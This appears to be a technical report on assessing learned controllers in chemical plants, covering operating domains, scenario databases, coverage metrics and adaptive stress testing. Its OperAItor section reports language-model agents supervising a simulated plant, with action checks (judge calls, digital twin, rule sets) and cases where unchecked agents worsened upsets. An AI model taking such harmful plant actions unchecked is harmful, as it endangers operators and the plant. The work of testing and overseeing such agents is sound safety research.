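All of this assumes that the domain people write down matches the one the model works with. Ryan and McDermid disputed this in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, presented at the SAFECOMP 2024 conference. People divide the world into roads, weather and pedestrians, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers, so the limits of what it can handle need not follow the human categories. Fog that is hard for a person may be easy for the model. One image-recognition network in their paper classified street art on a wall as a bus, though a person could easily tell what it was. They think that a more detailed written domain, more edge cases and more data would close some gaps but could also create false confidence.

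Ryan and McDermid propose starting from the human ODD, training the model, and then examining it to find where it actually works. Engineers include the gaps between the two domains in the safety analysis. For each gap, they first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system, and retrain only if the risk is severe and no better remedy exists. In operation, the monitor should then detect exits from the model's actual domain. Ryan and McDermid offer this as a position and say they are unsure how feasible it is. A major obstacle is translating findings about a model's internals into terms that a safety engineer can use.

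That translation should be easier for many process controllers than for a camera system, whose input is millions of pixel values that mean nothing individually. A controller for the reactor and column might receive thirty readings, each with a name and a unit. An engineer can vary them one at a time or in pairs in a simulator to find where control fails. If the controller also takes in the past several hours of each reading, the number of inputs grows quickly, but each still has a physical meaning.

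The written domain can still include conditions that the controller has not learned to handle. Suppose one supplier delivered the feed every winter and another every summer. The network may have learned to treat cold cooling water as a sign of the winter feed and adjust the reactor accordingly. If the summer supplier then delivers in January, the controller makes the wrong adjustment, even though the feed composition and water temperature are each well within their ranges. An engineer could find this gap by simulating winter water with summer feed, a combination absent from the plant's records.

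Such a finding, like earlier test results, is no longer valid once the model is retrained. Ryan and McDermid warn that retraining to close one gap can also change the model's domain elsewhere, so engineers would have to revise the safety measures and the monitor before deploying the new version.

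## What would a scenario database for a plant contain, and who could share it?

An operational design domain defines the conditions a controller has to cope with. A scenario database adds what goes wrong in those conditions, by how much and how often. Developers of automated driving systems already share such databases. Plants have the information to build one, but it is scattered across hazard studies, incident files and data archives, and most of it never leaves the site.

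### How developers fill a driving database

In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) distinguish knowledge-based scenarios, which specialists work out by analysis, from data-driven ones, which come from accident databases or recordings of everyday driving. Recordings of everyday driving can show how often one car cuts in on another and at what distance, but they contain very few serious crashes, and crash data leave out the cut-ins that ended safely. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) therefore combines records of ordinary driving, near-crashes and minor crashes with national crash data that include fatal accidents.

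Frequencies matter because a tester can turn them into an estimate of risk. In its simplest form, Op den Camp and de Gelder's calculation is

$$R = \sum_s f_s\, p_s\, c_s ,$$

where $f_s$ is how often scenario $s$ occurs, $p_s$ is the probability of a crash in it, estimated by simulation, and $c_s$ is the harm that such a crash does. A plant could use the same sum with plant stops in place of crashes. If a pump fails once in 2 years and the controller loses the plant in 10% of the simulated variants, that scenario contributes 0.05 stops a year. A cooling failure that happens once in 20 years and always stops the plant contributes just as much.

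The best-known shared collection is Safety Pool. According to the University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment*, it holds more than 270,000 scenarios, over 150 organisations have signed up, and UK regulators will use it when they approve automated driving systems. The University of Warwick explains that members can keep scenarios in their own library, share them with chosen partners or publish them. To encourage contributions, Autonomous Vehicle International reported, Safety Pool gives members credits for each scenario, based on its validity and how much it differs from the others, which they can exchange for access to more scenarios.

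Most databases cover one region or country and have their own format, so two European projects, SUNRISE and its successor SYNERGIES, have worked on a common interface that lets a tester search several databases at once. CCAM's *SYNERGIES* lists Safety Pool, the Dutch StreetWise and the French ADScene among the sources.

### What a plant could draw on

The closest equivalent to expert analysis in a plant is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the drawings section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For each combination, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what protects against it. For example, "no flow" in a cooling-water line leads to loss of condenser cooling. The study produces a long list of functional scenarios, but each scenario usually covers only one deviation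 and includes little about how fast anything happens. The team also tends to assume an ordinary controller, so the list may leave out upsets that a learned controller causes by itself.

Incident reports contain combinations of events that no study team thought of, such as a leak that starts while the spare pump is taken apart. But they cover only events bad enough to write up, so a problem that an operator caught in time may go unreported. The reports often discuss the cause at length but give few of the readings a simulation would need.

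The plant's data archive often holds years of readings at short intervals, and an engineer can take parameter ranges and frequencies from it. But it contains few severe upsets, and the readings from each one also include the effects of the response. Suppose the pressure in a column rises and the feed rate drops by 15% two minutes later. If an operator cut the feed to save the column, the drop was a response to the upset. A tester who replays both the pressure rise and the feed drop gives the new controller help that it won't have in service.

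Operators know things that nobody wrote down, such as which valve sticks on cold mornings, and this knowledge is lost when they retire. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, give the rapid retirement of experienced operators in Japan as a reason for their research. However, operators remember dramatic events better than frequent ones, and can rarely say whether a pressure took 5 minutes to fall or 15.

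Kubosawa and colleagues used another source, a simulator of a vinyl acetate plant with 36 ready-made malfunctions, including pump failures, changes in feed composition and heavy rain. They trained a reinforcement learning agent, which adjusts the setpoint of a PID controller, on random variants of one malfunction, a change in the pressure of the ethylene feed. The pressure moves to between 90% and 120% of normal over 0 to 30 minutes, and the agent starts to act after a delay of 0 to 60 minutes. These ranges amount to a logical scenario, though the paper doesn't use the term. A database would also have to record which variants a controller had trained on, so that testers could reserve others for testing.

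### Losing the condenser's cooling, at three levels

The liquid from a distillation column's condenser collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. One pump returns part of it to the column, and another sends the rest away as product.

In the functional scenario, the condenser loses most of its cooling while the plant is running steadily, and the cooling comes back some time later. The table below adds the numbers. The ranges in the middle column are invented, except for the drum level. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) builds scenarios around a simulated plant, and the right-hand column follows one of them.

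| Field | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Feed rate at the start | 70–110% of design | 100% |
| Liquid in the reflux drum at the start | 16–40 kmol | Normal level |
| Equipment out of service | None, or the spare reflux pump | None |
| Share of cooling effect that remains | 0–80% | 20% |
| Duration of the fault | 5 minutes to 8 hours | 23.2 minutes |
| Observation after the fault ends | Until the plant is steady again | 86.8 minutes |

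A fuller entry would also vary how quickly the cooling fails, as Kubosawa and colleagues did with their feed pressure.

A traffic scenario has starting conditions too, but for the cut-in they are little more than a gap and two speeds. The model behind OperAItor has 41 quantities that carry over from one moment to the next, such as the liquid on each tray of the column. Even one of them can matter a lot, as in the case of the reflux drum. In normal operation, 153.2 kmol of liquid an hour condenses into the drum and the same amount flows out, with the cooling-water valve about 60% open. With a fifth of the cooling effect left, opening the valve fully gives only 0.2 × 100/60, or a third, of the normal cooling at the same temperatures. If the inflow then drops to about 51 kmol an hour and the outflow stays the same, the drum loses 1.7 kmol a minute.

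The plant trips when 10.59 kmol is left. The level takes about 17 minutes to fall that far from 40 kmol, the highest level an operator may set, and about 3 minutes from 16 kmol, the lowest. The level controller would slow the fall by sending out less product, but a database entry without the starting level would still leave out much of what determines how hard the upset is to handle.

The database needs a field for equipment that is out of service, because a reflux pump failure is minor if the spare starts but serious if the spare is away for repair.

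A cut-in is over in seconds, so its description hardly needs a duration or a recovery time. For a plant, Vyas and Mercangöz set both by rule. They first ran the scenario with nobody intervening, and the plant stopped 13.2 minutes after the cooling failed. In the test itself, they kept the fault going for 10 minutes past that point so that a controller couldn't succeed by waiting. They kept watching for at least an hour after the last fault ended, and for at least two hours in all.

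### The Tennessee Eastman process

The longest-used public list of plant upsets belongs to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) offered the process to researchers as a test problem. It has 12 valves to manipulate and 41 measurements, and the program code was available on request. The process is still in use, and *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tested a fault detector on it in November 2026.

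The list has 20 disturbances. Seven are sudden steps, such as the loss of a feed or warmer cooling water. Five are random variations in the feeds or the cooling water, one is a slow drift in the reaction's speed, and two are sticking cooling-water valves. Downs and Vogel did not disclose what the remaining five were, but *Explainability* (2021) lists three as disturbed heat transfer and one as several sticking valves, which leaves one unknown. A hidden test in a shared database would probably also become known once enough people had the code.

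Four of the 20 disturbances affect the condenser, but none of the descriptions amounts to losing most of its cooling. The number of runs can also give a false impression of variety. The data set that Ammar Khodja and colleagues used has 10,000 runs of 48 hours each, but they cover only 20 kinds of upset, with 500 runs for each.

*Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, 2015) added eight more disturbances, in feed temperatures and the pressures of the feeds and cooling water. It also let the user scale a disturbance between 0 and 100% of its full size, which turns a fixed case into a range of cases.

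The main reason for the revision was that the same random disturbance could give different results with different solvers, the numerical routines that move a simulation forward in time. The program drew measurement noise and disturbances from the same stream of random numbers, and some solvers used up the stream faster than others. The chemistry was unaffected and older results remain correct, but two researchers who had switched on the same disturbance might not have tested the same thing. A database entry therefore needs the simulator version, the solver settings and the random number generator's starting value as well as the upset itself.

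### OperAItor's 20 scenarios

Vyas and Mercangöz point out that established test problems such as Tennessee Eastman need not include spare equipment, alarms, independent trips or rules about what an operator may do. Their simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 protective interlocks, six of which stop the plant.

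The software under test is a language model that supervises the control loops. It receives the alarms, the trends and a diagnosis. It may change setpoints or the feed rate, start a spare pump, or request an operation such as emergency cooling, but it can't move valves directly or override an interlock. The scenarios would also suit a controller trained on plant data, but language models learned mainly from text, so their results are weak evidence of how such a controller would perform.

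Vyas and Mercangöz built the scenarios from ten faults: four pump trips, a restricted reactor outlet, a hydrogen vent that slowly loses capacity, a heater stuck at full power, a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, the loss of condenser cooling, and a leak in the reflux drum. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two, and three have three, with the later faults starting up to 5 minutes after the first.

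The comparison covered five ways of checking the language model's proposals. In the first, the software checks only that the plant can accept the command, not what its effects would be. The second uses another call to the same language model to judge the proposal. The third simulates the action 30 minutes ahead on a digital twin, a copy of the simulation. The fourth applies a set of fixed rules, called ADMIT, to test whether the evidence, the agent's authority and the operating procedures support the action. The fifth adds a 30-minute projection to those rules.

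Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with each of the four language models when new alarms and similar events triggered the models' decisions.

| Language model | No check | Second call as judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
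| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The first three models stopped the plant in 5 to 8 scenarios with checked actions and in 7 without a check, so the checks made little difference. They made more difference for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, and for GPT-5 nano in a separate series where it could act again every 5 minutes. In that series, the plant stopped in 9 scenarios without a check, in 5 with either the digital twin or the rules, and in 11 with the language model as judge. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

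Some agents made matters worse. When the reflux drum leaked, an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, instead of 46 with no agent. In the scenario with the failing hydrogen vent, another unchecked agent kept cutting the feed rate and changing the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running through the fault but stopped about 50 minutes after it ended, because the drum ran low. With the language model as judge, the same thing happened about 2 minutes before the end of the observation period. A test that ended with the fault would have counted both runs as successes, and some of the recorded successes might have become stops if the observation period had been longer.

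Four scenarios include the loss of condenser cooling. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz tried a catalogue of permitted actions one at a time, such as starting a spare pump, changing the feed rate or moving a temperature setpoint. None kept the projected plant within its limits in any of the four. A combination of actions or a plant with more equipment might work. The database should list a different expected behaviour for these scenarios, perhaps a call to the operator followed by an orderly shutdown, because a controller that can't keep production going has not necessarily made a mistake.

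All these results come from a hypothetical plant. The real reaction normally takes place in a gas at much higher temperatures, and the trip limits do not come from a formal hazard study. Unlike any model of a real plant, the digital twin is an exact copy of the simulated plant and has access to its true state. The researchers also paused the simulation while the agent computed each decision. Mistral 7B with the digital twin averaged 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision, and a failed reflux pump stops the plant in 6.9 minutes.

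Two gaps matter more for a database. The scenarios have no frequencies, so 18 stops out of 20 is a count of chosen cases, not a rate. The diagnosis step also picks from a catalogue of known faults, which is easier than diagnosing an upset that nobody has catalogued.

### What companies could share

Driving companies can share scenarios because their cars use the same roads. If a car cuts in 40 m ahead at 22 m/s, any vehicle on that road may have to deal with it, whatever software is driving. But the companies share less than the size of Safety Pool suggests. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 employees of companies that develop automated vehicles. These companies rarely release records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires, and the data they do share are mostly of everyday driving. The interviewees saw safety knowledge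 as a competitive advantage, and the records can also reveal how a company builds and improves its models. The new UN rules require every vehicle to store safety-relevant data, as UN News reported, but this is for oversight and doesn't give competitors access.

Plant owners have similar reasons for secrecy. Feed compositions, temperatures and production rates can reveal a recipe or a company's costs, and a list of the upsets that stop a plant would help a saboteur. Plants also differ in design, so an outsider could do little with the numbers even if the owner published them. In OperAItor, the 13.2 minutes between the cooling failure and the trip depend on the size of one drum, the flows through it and the trip setting. Another column with the same fault might trip after 5 minutes or an hour.

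Faults in single pieces of equipment are easier to reuse. Pumps trip, valves stick and sensors read wrong in both refineries and water works. Tennessee Eastman and OperAItor model quite different plants, but their fault lists both include faulty valves and condenser problems. Oil and gas companies have pooled equipment failure records through the OREDA project since the 1980s, so confidentiality doesn't rule out sharing at this level. Such records could also supply the fault frequencies that OperAItor lacks.

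Each site still has to work out the consequences of a fault for its own plant. In OperAItor, a tripped duty pump stops the plant after 6.9 minutes if it is the reflux pump, 12.4 if it is the product pump, 38.7 if it is the pump at the bottom of the column and 71.1 if it is the feed pump. So a shared entry could record the pump trip, whether a spare is available and any loss of flow as a fraction of the design flow. Each site would then add its own starting states and run the scenario in its own simulator.

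Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a similar division for cars, in which companies would share a virtual platform of crash-prone road situations but keep private the models that handle them. They also propose universities as intermediaries. A public simulated plant could serve the same purpose as the shared platform, and Vyas and Mercangöz have released theirs under an open licence.

Such templates are limited because they describe equipment one piece at a time. In OperAItor's hydrogen vent scenario, a fault in the reactor spread to the column section, and the plant stopped because a drum there ran low. Such upsets depend on how a particular plant connects its units, so its owner would have to find them without much help from a shared list.

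### Who approves a car and who approves a plant

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities in the European Union test and approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Under type approval, the manufacturer submits one safety case for a design, and the decision covers all the thousands of copies it builds, including those sold in other countries in the 1958 Agreement. An authority that judges many manufacturers has good reason to want a common set of scenarios.

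Plant safety is assessed site by site. In Britain, a company that keeps large quantities of dangerous substances must send regulators a safety report for each site where it does so. The regulators examine the report and can prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient. The company itself normally reviews the addition of a new controller to an existing plant, so the first person to ask for a scenario database may be a site engineer rather than an official.

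That engineer has little official guidance. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) summarises a roundtable that the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) held in October 2024. Participants said that the UK had no regulatory framework for judging how safe an AI system would be in control of a plant. They also said that AI was still used much less for executive control than for design and monitoring, despite a clear drive to give it control. They thought it promising to carry out a HAZOP on the AI system with its developer, but this takes a lot of the developer's time, and they doubted that it would work at scale. A shared list of equipment faults would shorten the routine part of such a study and leave more of that time for upsets specific to the site.

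## How can coverage of plant upsets be measured?

Coverage measures how much of a plant's upset database its tests have exercised. It is the number of listed conditions or scenarios that occur in the tests, divided by the total number listed. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, describe coverage more broadly, as the degree to which a data set includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards of the ODD. Nobody can list all of those, so each practical measure counts something narrower. Shinde and colleagues still consider it an open question how much coverage is enough, because a statistical answer would require more scenarios than anyone can compute.

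### Single conditions and their combinations

The simplest measure is the share of ODD attributes exercised. Testers divide the range of each attribute into bands and count the bands that occur in at least one test. If attribute $i$ has $n_i$ bands and the tests reach $c_i$ of them, the coverage is

$$C_1 = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Suppose testers of the learned controller described earlier, which runs a reactor and distillation column, vary six conditions: feed rate, reactant content, catalyst poison, catalyst activity, cooling-water temperature and thermometer error. Dividing each condition into five bands gives 30 bands. Five tests can reach them all if the first puts every condition in its lowest band, the second puts every condition in the next band up, and so on. $C_1$ is then 100%, even though no test combines low catalyst activity with a high feed rate.

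Combinatorial or $t$-way coverage counts combinations of $t$ conditions:

$$C_t = \frac{\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations of bands in the tests}}{\sum_{i_1<\dots<i_t} n_{i_1} n_{i_2}\cdots n_{i_t}}.$$

Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of bands, for a total of 375. Each test covers 15 of these, one for each pair, so pairwise coverage needs at least 25 tests, and here 25 are enough. If the bands are numbered 0 to 4, the tests can be built by letting $a$ and $b$ run through all 25 combinations and setting the six conditions to $a$, $b$, $a+b$, $a+2b$, $a+3b$ and $a+4b$, all modulo 5. Covering every combination of all six conditions would take 5⁶ = 15,625 concrete scenarios.

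| Test set | Single bands (30) | Pairs (375) | Triples (2,500) | Complete combinations (15,625) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tests, all conditions in the same band | 100% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 25 tests, pairwise design | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0.16% |
| 125 tests, three-way design | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |

Pairwise testing is efficient if failures depend on two conditions at a time. But a controller that fails only when the feed rate is high, the catalyst is old and the thermometer reads low would pass all 25 tests unless one of them included that combination, and the tests cover only one in five three-way combinations.

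The condenser's limit rules out some combinations, such as the highest feed rates with the warmest cooling water. Testers can keep such a combination to check that the controller hands over. If they drop the test that contains it, they need extra tests to cover the 14 other pairs in that test.

Choosing the bands takes judgement, because a controller may work at one end of a band and fail at the other. Yildiz and colleagues mention a method, GUARD, that avoids bands by fitting a statistical model to the continuous ranges and dividing them into regions.

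The numbers become much larger when a condition varies over time. If the cooling-water temperature can take five levels in each of 24 hours, it can vary in 5²⁴ (about 6 × 10¹⁶) ways. At one second per simulation, running them all would take nearly two billion years. Pairwise coverage of the 24 hourly values is feasible, but it can miss a heatwave, because six hot hours in a row are a six-way combination. It makes more sense to describe the disturbance by its size, speed and duration and to count combinations of those, although this leaves out irregular patterns, such as a temperature that peaks twice.

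### Pairs of faults in a published test set

The same arithmetic applies to equipment faults, where ten faults give 45 pairs and 120 triples. The 20 OperAItor scenarios of Vyas and Mercangöz use ten faults. A count of their scenario table gives seven pairs in the two-fault scenarios and another seven in the three-fault ones. The set covers 14 of the 45 pairs (31%) and 3 of the 120 triples (2.5%).

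The feed pump trip and the restricted reactor outlet occur only on their own, which accounts for 17 of the 31 missing pairs. The heater stuck at full power never occurs with the failing hydrogen vent. That gap looks more serious because a hotter reactor makes hydrogen faster while the vent can release less of it.

The count of 14 pairs overstates coverage because it ignores order and timing. Three scenarios combine the loss of condenser cooling with the reflux pump trip, but in all three the cooling fails first and the pump trips 2 or 3 minutes later. If either fault can come first or both can start together, the 45 pairs become 135 cases, and the set contains only 14 of them.

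One fault can also hide the effects of others. In one scenario, the hydrogen vent starts to fail, the product pump trips 2 minutes later, and the pump at the bottom of the column trips 2 minutes after that. If nobody intervenes, the plant stops 12.9 minutes after the product pump trips. That is about as soon as if the product pump were the only fault, and long before the bottom pump alone would have stopped the plant. The scenario counts as a test of the vent and bottom pump faults in combination, but unless the controller deals with the product pump first, the run ends before that combination has much effect.

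Some untested combinations of faults are too rare to be worth testing. If two pumps each fail once in 2 years, independently of each other, and a repair takes a day, one will fail during the other's repair about once in 730 years. A power cut that stops all the pumps at once is much more likely. In OperAItor's list, the power cut would be a combination of four faults, so a count of pairs and triples would not include it. Engineers therefore have to look for common causes before they decide which combinations to count.

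### Counting types of scenario

A broader measure counts types of scenario. If a list has $K$ types and the tests or recordings contain $s_k$ scenes of type $k$, the share of types with at least $m$ scenes is

$$C_{\text{type}} = \frac{\left|\{k : s_k \ge m\}\right|}{K}.$$

The division is easy, but the scenes have to be labeled first, and each one takes a person 10 to 15 minutes. Yildiz and colleagues, of Stanford University and the automated-driving company Nuro, built SCOUT to label scenes automatically. They had 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated vehicles. Their list of 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, comes from a US study of human drivers.

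The researchers first trained a large vision-language model, which processes both images and text, on 8,000 labelled scenes, and used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from features that the car's perception software had already computed. On 2,000 other scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80 and the large model 0.84. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels found. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model, and needed 1.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 42.7 GB. The machine-made labels helped a good deal, since SCOUT scored only 0.70 when it learned from 10,000 scenes.

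These scores measure agreement with the labels on the first 10,000 scenes. Yildiz and colleagues treat those labels as human, but most came from an annotation program that experts had designed. The paper also gives no overall coverage figure for the fleet.

Labelling errors matter most for rare types. On average across the categories, about 18% of SCOUT's positive labels were wrong. That hardly affects the coverage of a common type, but if one scene is enough to count a type as covered, a single false label can make a type with no real scenes count as covered. A person could check five scenes of each of the 68 types in 57 to 85 hours, which is feasible for a fleet operator.

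A plant could label the upsets in its data archive in the same way, using the deviations in its hazard study as labels. Vyas and Mercangöz's results on diagnosis suggest how reliable the labels might be. When their monitoring system first confirmed a fault, a rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, and the language model GPT-5 mini did so in 18. Most errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a failing vent and a faulty pressure sensor. A program that labels old records should do better because it can use data from the whole upset. If it still labels vent failures as sensor errors, engineers will think they lack vent tests that they already have and overlook a shortage of sensor tests.

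### Matching the frequencies met in operation

A test set can contain every type of scenario and still give a misleading average if the proportions are wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure the mismatch with the total variation distance. If category $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the tests and $\theta_k$ of real operation, the distance is

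$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\pi_k - \theta_k| .$$

The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the test set and plant operation have no category in common. In the earlier example of a controller moved to a sister plant, the cooling water was above 22 °C 5% of the time at the old plant and 40% of the time at the new one. A test set with the old proportions has a distance of ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35 from operation at the new plant.

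The difficulty is that nobody knows the real shares exactly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from a prior guess $y_k$, which they treat as if it rested on $n_0$ observations. If $r_k$ of $n$ real observations fall into category $k$, the updated estimate is

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{n_0\, y_k + r_k}{n_0 + n}.$$

The right weight for the guess, $n_0$, is hard to determine, so they use a range of weights and report a range of distances. Suppose the sister plant's engineers expect warm water on 5% of days, give that guess a weight of 5 to 20 days, and then record 12 warm days out of 30. The estimated share of warm days is 35% at the lower weight and 26% at the higher one, so the distance for a test set with 5% warm days is 0.21 to 0.30. If the engineers instead record 120 warm days out of 300, the range narrows to 0.33 to 0.34.

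This calculation assumes that the observations are independent, though Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to relax this. The assumption fits a plant poorly because thirty days in August all belong to one summer. If the engineers counted a reading every minute, they would have 43,200 observations, and the calculation would give an almost certain estimate based on one month's weather.

The paper's example has five factors with two values each, such as day or night, which gives 32 categories. It compares 1,600 artificial driving scenarios, which deliberately include extra bad weather and night driving, with the estimated real frequencies. For $n_0$ between 5 and 20, the distance is only 0.0011 to 0.0045, which the paper describes as highly representative. The distances are probably this small because the example also uses the scenarios' own counts as the observations of real traffic. They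 rise in proportion to $n_0/(n_0+1600)$, exactly as the formula predicts in that case. If so, the distance between the scenarios and the prior guess alone would be about 0.37. The example illustrates the calculation but gives no reason to think that real test sets match real traffic.

A small distance isn't always desirable either, because testers may want half their tests in warm water, where the controller does worse. They can then correct the average by weighting each condition's result by its share of real operation. In the sister-plant example, a half-and-half test set gives a raw average of 10.5 hours off specification per 1,000, which weighting corrects to the old plant's 1.95.

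Weighting cannot correct for a category that has no tests, and the gap barely increases the distance if the category is rare. An upset that takes up 0.1% of operating time but never occurs in the tests adds only about 0.001. A test set with no cooling failures could therefore look almost perfectly representative, so testers need to check coverage of upset types separately.

### The denominator

Each of these measures is a percentage of a list that people choose, and the result depends heavily on their choice. OperAItor's scenarios use ten faults, which form 45 pairs, so the 14 pairs tested give 31% coverage. Its simulator offers 18 faults, which form 153 pairs, and counting all of those would lower coverage to 9% for the same tests. A company can therefore raise its figure by shortening its list or merging its bands.

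Covering everything on a list gives no evidence about what the list omits. SCOUT's 68 types leave out incidents that involve only one driver, so a fleet could cover all of them without encountering a skid off a bend. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare frequencies only where real conditions overlap with the ODD, so a condition that the vehicle meets outside its ODD doesn't affect the score. In a plant, a learned controller might make two setpoints swing against each other and cause an upset with no equipment fault. Testing every pair and triple of faults would not be a systematic search for such upsets. These omissions have to be addressed separately in an argument about residual risk.

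The best argument for measuring coverage is that it reveals gaps in testing, even where it can't prove safety. For example, a grid pairing OperAItor's ten faults shows that nobody tested the stuck heater with the failing vent, so an engineer can add that test. Yildiz and colleagues likewise want to find high-risk interactions that are scarce in a driving data set, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the differences between categories to decide which scenarios to generate next. A written list also lets a reviewer point out omissions, such as a power cut.

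This defence is convincing as long as the list can grow. If an incident report reveals a new type of upset, adding it to the list should lower coverage, and the engineers should treat the fall as useful information. A coverage figure in a safety case is therefore of little use without the list, its date, the bands and the combinations the testers excluded.

### What Japanese ministries ask of plants

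Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) include specific requests about coverage. They apply to refineries and chemical plants, and adapt a general machine learning quality guideline from AIST, a national research institute. The second edition has three levels of strictness, based on how much harm a wrong output could do and how much performance the owner expects.

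| Level | Cases to include | Data for those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each major risk factor, and combinations with serious risks | Enough for each case, sampled without expected bias |
| 2 | In principle, pairwise coverage of particularly important risk factors | Also an approximate probability for each case, and a check that the data match it |
| 3 | Pairwise, three-way or other coverage, depending on the use and the severity of the risk | Also an indicator of how well the data cover each case |

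The guidelines distinguish coverage from uniformity. A data set has coverage if no relevant situation is missing, and uniformity if situations occur in it as often as they do in operation. Under the guidelines, developers should balance the two, because a data set that matches operating frequencies may contain too few dangerous cases.

They also address how the list is chosen. Plant engineers must check that the developers have identified the attributes related to risk, and level 3 requires a formal hazard analysis such as a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. These requirements make it harder to shorten the list for convenience, though they don't guarantee that it is complete.

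How strict this is depends on the plant's other protection. In one of the guidelines' examples, a reinforcement learning system proposes operating settings in a plant where independent interlocks and shutdown systems provide the safety. Its ratings lead to level 2 at most, and so to pairwise coverage, though the Liaison Council warns that similar systems may need a different rating. For the six conditions above, level 2 could mean as few as 25 cases, a small burden for anyone with a simulator. But the guidelines require developers to verify the simulator thoroughly and to test a reinforcement learning system before it starts work, even if it will keep learning afterwards.

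The provision for missing data is the weakest. If developers can't get enough training data for a case, they may loosen the coverage standard, provided they record what tests of the complete system must check individually. This is reasonable for occasional gaps, but plants have little data on most severe upsets, so the exception could apply to many of the cases that matter most. Much of the safety argument would then depend on the later tests.

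The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes a project in which Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR trained a reinforcement learning system on a simulator to propose energy-saving settings to operators, then tested it on the past year of data from the real plant. A year of data covers every season, but it has only about a 5% chance of including a cooling failure that happens once in 20 years.

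The refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks designed a system that sends its settings directly to the plant. They required it to indicate when the plant is operating outside the range it was trained on, and to keep the rate at which it wrongly judges the plant to be inside that range below a set level. This warning could reveal a gap in the tests to operators, but only if the plant measures the condition that has changed.

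## Can automated search in a simulator find the upsets that defeat a learned controller?

With a coverage table, engineers choose all their tests in advance. An automated search uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next one, so it can move towards conditions in which the controller fails. Researchers have found failures this way in collision avoidance software for aircraft, in driving systems and, in a few studies, in controllers for simulated plants. Each failure is a concrete scenario that an engineer can replay and explain. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because the controller may still fail in conditions the search never tried.

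### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, the controller under test stays fixed while a second agent, the search agent, uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances it faces. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the search agent chooses a disturbance and the simulator applies it, lets the controller respond, and returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. In a plant, the search agent might choose a new disturbance for every minute of the run, such as a drop in cooling-water flow, a change in the feed or an error in a sensor reading.

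The search agent needs no access to the inner workings of the simulator or the controller. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, ask only that the simulator can load a starting state, advance by one step, and report whether the run has ended and whether it has failed. The agent looks for the likeliest sequence of disturbances $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ that ends in a failure. In state $s$, its reward for disturbance $a$ is

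$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues} \\ -\alpha - \beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(s) & \text{if the run ends without a failure.} \end{cases}$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities $p(a)$, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum that the agent can collect step by step. An improbable disturbance lowers the reward more than a probable one. $\mathrm{Dist}(s)$ measures how far the run stayed from a failure, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are very large, so the agent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more probable way to cause one. Suppose either a pump failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or ten successive feed changes with a probability of 0.3 each would stop the plant. The pump failure lowers the reward by 9.2 and the feed changes lower it by 12.0, so the agent should choose the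 pump failure.

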